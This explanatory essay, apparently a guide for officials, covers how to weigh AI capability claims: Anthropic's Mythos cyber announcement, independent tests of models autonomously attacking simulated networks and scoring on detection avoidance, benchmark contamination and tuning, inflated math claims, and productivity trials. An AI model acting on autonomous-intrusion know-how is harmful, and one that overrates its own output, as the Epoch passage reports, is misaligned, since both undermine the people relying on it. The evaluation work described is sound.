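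| 5% | 7% | 33% | 80% |
| 20% | 27% | 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

The officials disagree as much after the announcement as they did before it. After two tests, they all think the claim is probably true, though the most sceptical official still has real doubts.

Officials will disagree less if they match the past cases to the kind of claim, since old forecasts are more relevant to a developer's promises about 2030 than to what its model can do today. Choosing the cases before the announcement also helps, because nobody yet knows whom each set will favour. If officials still disagree, they can run the calculation with two or three starting beliefs, as in the table, and see whether the decision changes.

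Institutions cannot simply apply the Treasury's correction to AI claims, because it always adjusts in the same direction. Assuming higher costs and smaller benefits is cautious when the danger is wasting public money. But if the claim is that a model can break into a hospital's computers, discounting it makes the ministry less prepared. How much the ministry should believe the claim is also a separate question from how sure it must be before it acts. A correction for optimism would not have helped the forecasters of 2022 either, who underestimated AI's chance of success in the mathematical olympiad.

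Officials who cannot agree on a starting belief would often do better to pay for another test than to keep arguing about history. The second test should use different tasks and preferably a different team. If the first test's questions had leaked into the model's training data and the second test reused them, officials would learn almost nothing new.

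## When a company warns about its own model, is that evidence or advertising?

People tend to believe statements that hurt the speaker. A car maker that recalls a model because of faulty brakes loses money, so few people would mistake the recall for advertising. An AI developer's warning is harder to interpret, because a company that says its model can break into computers is admitting to a danger but also claiming that the model is extremely capable.

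A warning can hurt the company that issues it. It invites regulation, may frighten customers, and delays sales if the company holds the model back while its rivals sell theirs. But it can also advertise the model's power to investors and to buyers who want a powerful model, and it may help bring in rules that hurt competitors more. Suppose a new law requires a $20 million safety test for every advanced model. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the annual revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. The larger company could sincerely believe the test is necessary and still benefit from it.

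### Criti-hype

Raji and colleagues use "criti-hype", a word from a 2021 essay by Lee Vinsel, for critics who believe a company's claims and fear the results. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to Meta's investors. Investors pay for the idea that Meta can make people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds is repeating the company's sales pitch.

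Vinsel thought criti-hype wasted attention. He adopted the phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, for fears about technologies that barely work. Nordmann made a similar complaint about the ethics of brain implants. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode with Vinsel as guest, applied the idea to AI and suggested that people who predict ruin are often selling something.

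The charge of criti-hype is fair when the critic has not checked whether the product works. But the charge assumes that the product does not do what people fear, which is also a capability claim. People who warned about nuclear weapons in 1946 agreed with the bomb's makers about its power, and they were right. Nobody can identify criti-hype from the tone of a warning, so someone has to test the product.

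### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text, often convincingly, for several paragraphs. It published only a small version at first because, it said, it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam or abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November.

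Many researchers objected. Some journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, but most scientists could not examine it, so the claim of danger spread before they could check it. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-sized copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

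OpenAI's claim about what GPT-2 could do was true. In a study that OpenAI cited in November, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. OpenAI's forecast of harm was wrong for GPT-2, or at least much too early, because cheap machine-written spam became a nuisance only with later models.

OpenAI had something to gain from the attention. The month after the announcement, it set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Yet OpenAI also said it was not sure withholding the model was right and called the decision an experiment, which would be unusual in an advertisement. OpenAI may well have been sincere, but it overestimated the danger.

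### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI when it announced GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for strong security, was 27 years old.

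Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source groups. In the same announcement, it published the price it would charge participants for access afterwards.

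Anthropic's announcement contained three kinds of claim that a single test could not settle. Anthropic made a capability claim about what Mythos could do, a forecast that such abilities would soon spread to other developers, and a claim about society, that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe".

AISLE, a security start-up, said that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, responded on X by dismissing the affair as "BS from self-delusion". Both had interests of their own, since AISLE sells AI security tools and LeCun has long argued that language models are the wrong route to machine intelligence.

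US officials took the opposite view and warned the heads of banks about the model. *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, a news story about the quarrel, describes an emergency meeting at the Federal Reserve. No independent results were public at that point, so both the officials and LeCun were judging the model mainly from what Anthropic and its rivals had said about it.

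### What the independent tests found

The first detailed outside results came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

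The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly protected networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Mythos also failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the equipment.

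The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos, supplied by Anthropic, completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Anyone who had quoted the earlier failure as a limit of Mythos was soon out of date, even though the model's name had not changed.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level in the institute's tests, and that it too completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This weakened the idea that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but it also confirmed Anthropic's forecast that the ability would spread. Critics who cited GPT-5.5 as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated tended to overlook that forecast.

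Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most careful attempt to settle the argument, separated finding a security flaw from working out how to use it, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. It combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure the second skill. On the combined results, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

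Epoch AI also explained why informed people had disagreed. Some comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on tests that both models had nearly mastered, so the scores could no longer show a difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic was also paying for a very large search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

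AISLE claimed that small models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had shown off, and apparently they could. However, recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and neither is the same as completing a 32-step attack. AISLE's point about recognising flaws was reasonable, but LeCun went too far when he used it to dismiss the whole affair.

### What became of the flaws?

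Anthropic could not publish most of its findings in April, since describing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the software's maintainers about 90 days before publishing it. Anthropic's May update therefore called published flaws a lagging indicator of what its model could do. This is a good reason to withhold findings, but a company with no findings could give the same reason.

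Anthropic did allow for some checking later. On the day of the announcement, it published coded fingerprints of many of its unreleased findings. No one can read a finding from its fingerprint, but once the finding is public, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that it existed in that form on that date. Anthropic also promised to report on the project within 90 days and did so after about six weeks. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, quoted figures from the company's new dashboard showing that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 97.

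In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", complained that the company was withholding details, and said it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about details was reasonable, but his claim about other models went further than the evidence, which did not settle the question.

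By November the totals were much larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that Anthropic listed 37,966 findings, of which its public register marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck had traced 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of attackers using only two of them. It called the record damning. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it also has an interest in how people see a new competitor.

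Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found that the numbers were correct but that VulnCheck had misinterpreted some of them. The figure of 217 covered only flaws with the status "fixed" in the register, whereas maintainers had issued repairs for 629. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of the 37,966 findings to maintainers, who had repaired about 12% of those, compared with about 6% in May. These figures exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft repaired in their own products.

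Anthropic's most flattering number, that 94.2% of its findings were real, needs the same care because it covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to repair as real. Even so, it implies about 6,000 genuine findings, so Anthropic did not exaggerate when it said "thousands", though it probably did, at least in part, when it said "high-severity". Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

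Two maintainers had such different experiences that quoting only one would give a very misleading picture. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that specialists have examined more thoroughly than almost any other. In the spring, Mythos found one minor flaw in it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic later sent Stenberg 45 more reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by November, 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. The hobbyist who maintains a program called radare2 received 372 reports and spotted no false ones. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) adds that these reports went well beyond the flaws an OpenAI tool had already found.

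The small number of attacks is poor evidence against the original warning. Attackers can't easily use a flaw that nobody has told them about, and a programme that repaired flaws in time would also leave them few to use. VulnCheck has a stronger argument about the repairs. Anthropic had found flaws much faster than people could check them, and volunteers had to do much of the checking.

### The hardened network

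In December the AI Security Institute published results from its hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newest model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

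The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

These results concern OpenAI's models, so they do not show that Mythos could have done the same in April, but they support Anthropic's forecast about where the technology was heading. They also bear on a second warning. In August, before releasing its next model, OpenAI said it might be seeing a shift towards what it calls "Critical" ability, which includes breaking into many well-protected real systems without human help. The institute said its December results supported that rating.

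*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, was more reserved. It found that the model posed a "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% for avoiding detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. The institute could not test this ability because its network was undefended.

| Claim | Who made it | How it held up by December 2026 |
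|---|---|---|
| Mythos is a leap in using software flaws | Anthropic | Held: outside tests found a clear jump |
| Mythos is a leap in finding flaws | Anthropic | Unsettled: earlier models were already good, and spending rose sharply |
| It has found thousands of serious flaws | Anthropic | Mostly held, though its severity ratings were too high |
| Other developers will soon have similar abilities | Anthropic | Held, within about two months |
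| The consequences could be severe | Anthropic | Not yet tested |
| The alarm is "self-delusion" | LeCun | Failed as a judgement of the model's abilities |
| Smaller models can do much of the same analysis | AISLE | Partly held, for recognising flaws |
| Mythos finds flaws no better than other models | Schneier | Unsettled |
| The project has led to few repairs | VulnCheck | Held, though it undercounted them |

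Anthropic did better than its critics on what the model could do. The critics did better on the project's practical results.

### The quarrel over motives in September 2026

By September the warnings had expanded from hacking to the survival of humanity. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly called for a pause in AI development, and other employees' warnings filled the news for a week. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the company favoured a coordinated slowdown across the industry. It reports that Amodei also called for one, said the companies might need an exemption from competition law to arrange it, and promised to let independent evaluators work permanently in Anthropic's offices.

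Both companies were considering going public, and US congressional elections were approaching. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The agency's story, which ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), also quotes Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team. She objected that talk of human extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war. Vinsel had made much the same point about wishful worries.

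In government, the loudest scepticism came from the White House. President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Both men also had a stake in AI's success, because AI had driven much of the country's recent economic growth and Trump had made deals that tied the economy more closely to the companies.

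Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. The company therefore probably did not invent its concern for the share sale, although a company can follow a self-serving strategy for years. OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence than a speech, but how much better depends on the length of the pause, because a company gives up little by waiting a week.

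Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns. He hinted that the business was not ready either, so the company may not have given up anything it wanted by waiting. He added that he would have no problem telling investors that safety had cost them money, and an official could later check whether he ever had to tell them that.

The call for a coordinated slowdown is weak evidence of motive. If every laboratory stops for three months, none loses ground to the others, and each saves money on computing. A company could want that without fearing its own models. But a company that did fear them would also ask for a joint slowdown, because if it stopped alone, it would lose customers to rivals who might be less careful.

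### How could an official tell a sincere warning from a strategic one?

Actions can reveal more than words if they are easier for a sincere speaker to take than for an insincere one. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973, using the example of job applicants who study partly to prove their ability. The same idea applies to a developer that withholds a model.

Suppose selling a model to everyone would bring in $300 million over six months, while withholding it with a dramatic warning would bring publicity worth $100 million. A developer that privately thinks the model is harmless would lose $200 million by withholding it, so it will sell. A developer that expects selling it to lead to $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers will withhold it. Outsiders can then infer from the decision what the developer believes. But if a shortage of computers would limit sales to $50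 million, both kinds of developer will withhold the model, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Institutions should therefore ask what the company gave up by withholding the model.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is moderate evidence of sincerity on this test. The company gave up general sales of its best model. It said in April that it would widen access as it developed safeguards, and in October it opened its most capable models to security professionals who pass a check. But a company that wanted to serve its best customers first might have behaved in much the same way, and providing free use costs a developer less than the listed price.

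A warning, like a promise, is more believable if it is specific enough to test, and if the company gives an outside body the model and lets it publish whatever it finds. Anthropic's promise of resident evaluators is useful to the extent that they can publish without its permission, and less so if it can replace them with friendlier ones. (Amodei has already named the group he would prefer, METR.)

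The rules a company asks for are evidence of its sincerity too. A sincere company should accept rules that bind it at least as tightly as they bind its smaller rivals, such as tests that get harder as models get more powerful. If it supports regulation in speeches but opposes each actual bill, officials have good reason to doubt it. They can also check whether it warned about models it had no plans to sell.

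### Why motive does not settle truth

Knowing whether a company believes its own warning would not show whether the warning is true. OpenAI was probably sincere about GPT-2 and overestimated the harm, and LeCun's word "self-delusion" allows that Anthropic meant what it said. A marketing department can also choose to publicise a danger because it is real and impressive. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat the documents published with new models as advertising, but adds that this does not make everything in them false.

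Suppose a bank thinks there is a 10% chance that a current model could take over its branch network. It raises that estimate after a developer issues a warning, then learns that publicists planned the warning. If the developer would have issued it whether or not it was true, the warning has a likelihood ratio of one, and the bank should return to 10%. Dropping to 2% would be a mistake, because the publicists' involvement isn't evidence that the model is weak. Many dismissals of Mythos made this mistake by treating a reason to ignore Anthropic's announcement as a reason to think the model weak.

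A company's motive matters most before anyone has tested its claim, when its word is nearly the only evidence. Once the institute had watched Mythos take over a simulated network, Anthropic's reasons for announcing the model had no bearing on whether it could do so. Those reasons still mattered for what the institute had not tested, including how the model would perform against a defended network and how serious the unpublished flaws were. A bank still had to rely partly on Anthropic's word on those questions, so it had good reason to ask what the company stood to gain.

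## What evidence separates a real shift from an impressive demonstration?

The British institute's tests were strong evidence about Mythos because a model that could not attack networks would have failed them. Officials can judge other evidence by asking how hard it would be to produce if the claim were false. The table orders six common kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest and shows how each usually misleads.

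| Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Chosen demonstration | The developer shows the best of many attempts |
| Developer's benchmark score | The questions leaked into the training data, or the developer tuned the model to the test |
| Unseen test | There are few tasks, and the markers make mistakes |
| Independent evaluation | The tasks differ from the work that the claim is about |
| Field trial | The people or tasks are unusual, or the model is out of date by the time of publication |
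| Result anyone can check | The result is correct, but it is not the result the speaker described |

The order is only a guide. A developer that publishes its tasks, settings and failures may provide better evidence than an outsider with a badly designed test.

### Demonstrations and scores

A model that succeeds at a task only 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts, and a developer can show the audience only that success. With early access to Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick asked it for "the most impressive thing I can share with people when you launch" and published the video it made on the first attempt. Mollick was unusually open in telling readers the prompt and the number of attempts, but had still asked for whatever the model did best, so the video was evidence of the model's peak and provided little evidence of its ordinary work.

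A benchmark scores a model on every task in a fixed set, so the developer cannot show only the successes. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out) and 100% on ExploitBench (attacking software). When Epoch AI tried the same model on Epoch's own work, it met 65% of the requirements. Both results can be accurate because they measure different things, but a buyer who had read only OpenAI's scores would have expected too much.

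A high score can also mean that the questions and answers were in the model's training data. In 2024, Scale AI checked for this by writing about 1,200 new problems modeled on a popular school arithmetic test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest did about as well as on the original test. So leaked questions had inflated some scores but did not explain the success of the best models.

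Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing its questions. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked 32nd.

Comparisons between models need checking too. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI systems, pointed out that OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. That is a fair way to test a product that normally does this. But OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions, so part of the apparent jump may have come from the difference in testing conditions.

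Some benchmarks are faulty. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks and rated three as flawed and one as verified. The other four had not published enough information for a verdict. Combining many tests into one index reduces the effect of any faulty one, but it hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that Astra topped Epoch's general index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The software engineering score would matter more to a firm choosing a model for programming.

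### Questions the model has not seen

New questions are the obvious remedy for leaks. Mantell and Stewart give an example from the video game Slay the Spire. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. But the game is nearly ten years old, and the models had probably been trained on a great deal of advice about it, so the researchers also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% at the original's. That setting is easier in the sequel, so the higher figure does not show that Astra plays the new game better, but a model that only remembered old advice would probably have done badly.

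For the First Proof challenge of February 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their setters solved them. An internal OpenAI model attempted all ten. PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success* reports that experts thought at least five of the proofs were probably right, and that another that had first looked right turned out to be wrong.

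Leaked answers could not explain this result, which makes it much better evidence than a score on an old exam. But the test had only ten problems, and experts had to mark them. OpenAI also acknowledged that on some problems its staff chose the best of several attempts, so the result still reflects some selection.

### Taking one claim from wording to evidence

Stanford HAI's framework is a way to work out what evidence a claim needs. One of its examples is Anthropic's statement that Claude shows "graduate-level reasoning". Developers often support this kind of claim with GPQA, a test made up of difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a research council reads the statement and considers using a model to rank applications for chemistry grants.

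1. **Decide what kind of thing the claim is about.** "Graduate-level reasoning" is a construct, which no test measures directly.
2. **State the claim exactly.** The council does not need to know whether the model reasons. It needs to know whether "the model's ranking agrees with an expert panel's as closely as a second panel's would". That is a criterion, and the council can measure it.
3. **Compare the claim with the evidence.** GPQA tested whether the model could choose the right answer out of four. Ranking applications means judging proposals that have no known right answer, so the council needs a different test. It could take 200 old applications that were never public, have two panels and the model rank them separately, and compare the three lists.

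The research behind the guide uses five kinds of validity, each covering a way a test can fail to support a claim. The table applies them to the council's problem.

| Kind of validity | What the council should ask |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the chemistry in the applications? |
| Criterion | Do models with higher scores also agree more with expert panels? |
| Construct | Does a high score reflect reasoning, or recall and the elimination of silly options? |
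| External | Would the result hold for applications in a new field, or in another language? |
| Consequential | What happens to applicants if the council relies on the score? |

A more modest claim would not need this extra work. If the developer had said only that its model answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the GPQA score would be enough to support the claim.

The framework shows whether a test supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Stanford HAI warned in September 2025 that a model could solve olympiad problems without having an expert's mathematical reasoning, because experts also need adaptability and common sense. It was right about what olympiad scores could support. Yet within about a year, models were proving theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, and an official who had read "unsupported" as "false" would have been badly surprised. A poorly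 matched test can also shift a belief slightly. If the council's model had scored 25% on GPQA, the score expected from guessing, the council could have skipped the second test.

### Ten problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that records which ones remain open. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers searched for answers using thousands of GPT-5 queries. One of them, Mark Sellke, announced that they had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems and made progress on eleven others.

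Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

The solutions were correct, and nobody had faked anything. The error was treating "listed as open" as "previously unsolved", which turned a claim about searching the literature into a claim about discovering mathematics. Asking Stanford's second question (what did they actually test?) would have quickly exposed it. A result that anyone can check may still mislead. In this case, a reader who checked all ten proofs would have found them sound.

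Searching the literature is useful because old results are often buried in papers on other subjects or described in unfamiliar terms. Critics who took the episode to show that the models could do nothing in mathematics underestimated them. In January 2026, AI systems produced a proof for another Erdős problem, number 728, and no one could find that proof in earlier work.

### Seven hundred papers and a denominator

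OpenAI was more careful with its next large releases. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presented ten results by an early version of Astra, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. It put the cost of the computing needed to find them at roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned how many problems the model had tried without success. (Willison also took the $2,000 as the cost of each solution, which would make them ten times as expensive.)

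OpenAI called the ten results "a selection", but readers could not tell how many problems the model had tried. Its success rate would have been 100% if it had tried ten problems and 0.25% if it had tried 4,000. The proofs would be equally correct in both cases, and even one would show that the model can sometimes solve such problems. But a mathematician deciding whether to give the model a problem of their own wants to know how likely it is to help.

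On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). That is a rate of about 9%, and the share solved outright must be lower because the 372 include partial progress. The result is still extraordinary, since people had failed to solve these problems. The rate would be easier to interpret if outsiders knew how OpenAI chose the 4,000, because neglected problems would be easier to solve than famous ones.

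The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which the author must justify every step, and a small, well-tested program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. An author who leaves a gap must mark it with the word "sorry". Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs of the ten August results contained no "sorry", so they had no missing steps.

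The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. Retraction Watch explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Such mistakes are ordinary in mathematics, and the faulty argument could not have been fully proved in Lean. Three papers out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only errors found within a day. Roughly 400 papers had no computer-checked proof, and mathematicians needed far longer to read them. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

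Even with a perfect Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem and that the result is new. If someone defines the objects in a theorem so carelessly that none exist, the theorem is trivially true and Lean will accept it. Lean would not have helped check whether the results were new in the Erdős episode.

These two checks are much quicker than reading a whole proof, as the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. The hypothesis concerns the pattern of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Linford (2026), in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*, reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude, that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that other mathematicians soon ran the Lean version successfully. No one could read that many pages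 in a reasonable time, but the formal statement of the hypothesis takes only a few lines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The evidence that the theorem is true could hardly be better. But Alpöge is an expert, and the proof doesn't show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, so it gives officials weaker evidence of what Claude could have done for someone with less training.

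### When programmers felt faster

Most work has nothing like Lean to check it, so the best evidence often comes from a field trial, in which people do their real jobs with and without the system. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known example, an experiment by METR. METR recruited 16 programmers, at $150 an hour, who had worked for an average of five years on large, public software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. When AI was allowed, most of them used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

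The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

The programmers were highly skilled and had no obvious reason to mislead METR, but they thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Institutions should therefore be wary of surveys in which staff estimate how much time AI saves them. Checking the AI's output probably accounts for part of the slowdown. The programmers accepted less than 44% of the code it suggested and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and tidying its output.

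The trial's result is narrower than many people who cite it think. It covered 16 programmers using early-2025 tools on software they already knew thoroughly, where an assistant helps least. It did not show that AI slows down programmers in general, and METR warned against reading it that way.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it the following February. Programmers who had been in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both results are consistent with no effect. METR concluded that the trial had probably underestimated the benefit, and decided to redesign it. Some programmers had refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held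 back some tasks for the same reason, so the missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped most.

A smaller METR study shows why a model can score well on tests and still slow programmers down. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from the projects in the first trial. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as it stood because, for example, it lacked documentation or did not meet the project's standards for clear code. A benchmark that counted only the automatic tests would have recorded more than a third of the tasks as finished.

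### Grading models as employees

Epoch AI designed its work test to score what such benchmarks leave out. Mantell and Stewart described the design in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks from five kinds of work, including graphic design, short research reports and the study of AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

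The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They were much weaker at designing an informative experiment or deciding what a result meant. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, drew a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. They also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

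The November results made the difference between scores and useful work even clearer. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 on Epoch's general index, roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra. But when Hong marked the two models' work by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better work by people, which is a problem for any office that plans to let a model check its own work.

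Epoch AI marked its own test by its own standards, which weakens the evidence somewhat, because an organisation may be slow to admit that a machine can do its job. Epoch did, however, drop one task because a model had become good enough at it. The test is also small. Epoch had earlier looked at benchmarks that claim to measure economically valuable work, and concluded that progress on them would go along with economic usefulness but that their tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation.

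The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. It uses freelance projects that clients had paid for, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. A briefing should include both that a firm could not have handed most of this work to Fable 5 and that the share AI could do had grown more than sixfold.

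### Why a failure shows less than a success

A model that passes a fair test can do the task, but failing doesn't prove that it can't, because the cause may be a poor prompt, missing tools or too small a computing budget. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is hard to interpret because the Center for AI Safety used both newer models and better software for giving them tools and instructions. With that software, the older models might have passed some of the tasks they failed. Splitting the Tower of Hanoi into single moves had a similar effect.

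Independent evaluators often use one standard set-up for every model. Epoch AI, for example, has run benchmarks with the developers' default settings and the same style of prompt. This makes comparisons fair, but a developer or an attacker who spends a month finding the best way to use a model will get better results from it.

The odds from the audit example show how much this matters. Suppose a ministry again starts with a 20% belief that a model is capable. With a good set-up, a capable model passes the test 80% of the time and an incapable one 10%. With a weak set-up, those rates fall to 40% and 5%.

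| | Good set-up | Weak set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model passes | 80% | 40% |
| Incapable model passes | 10% | 5% |
| Belief after a pass | 67% | 67% |
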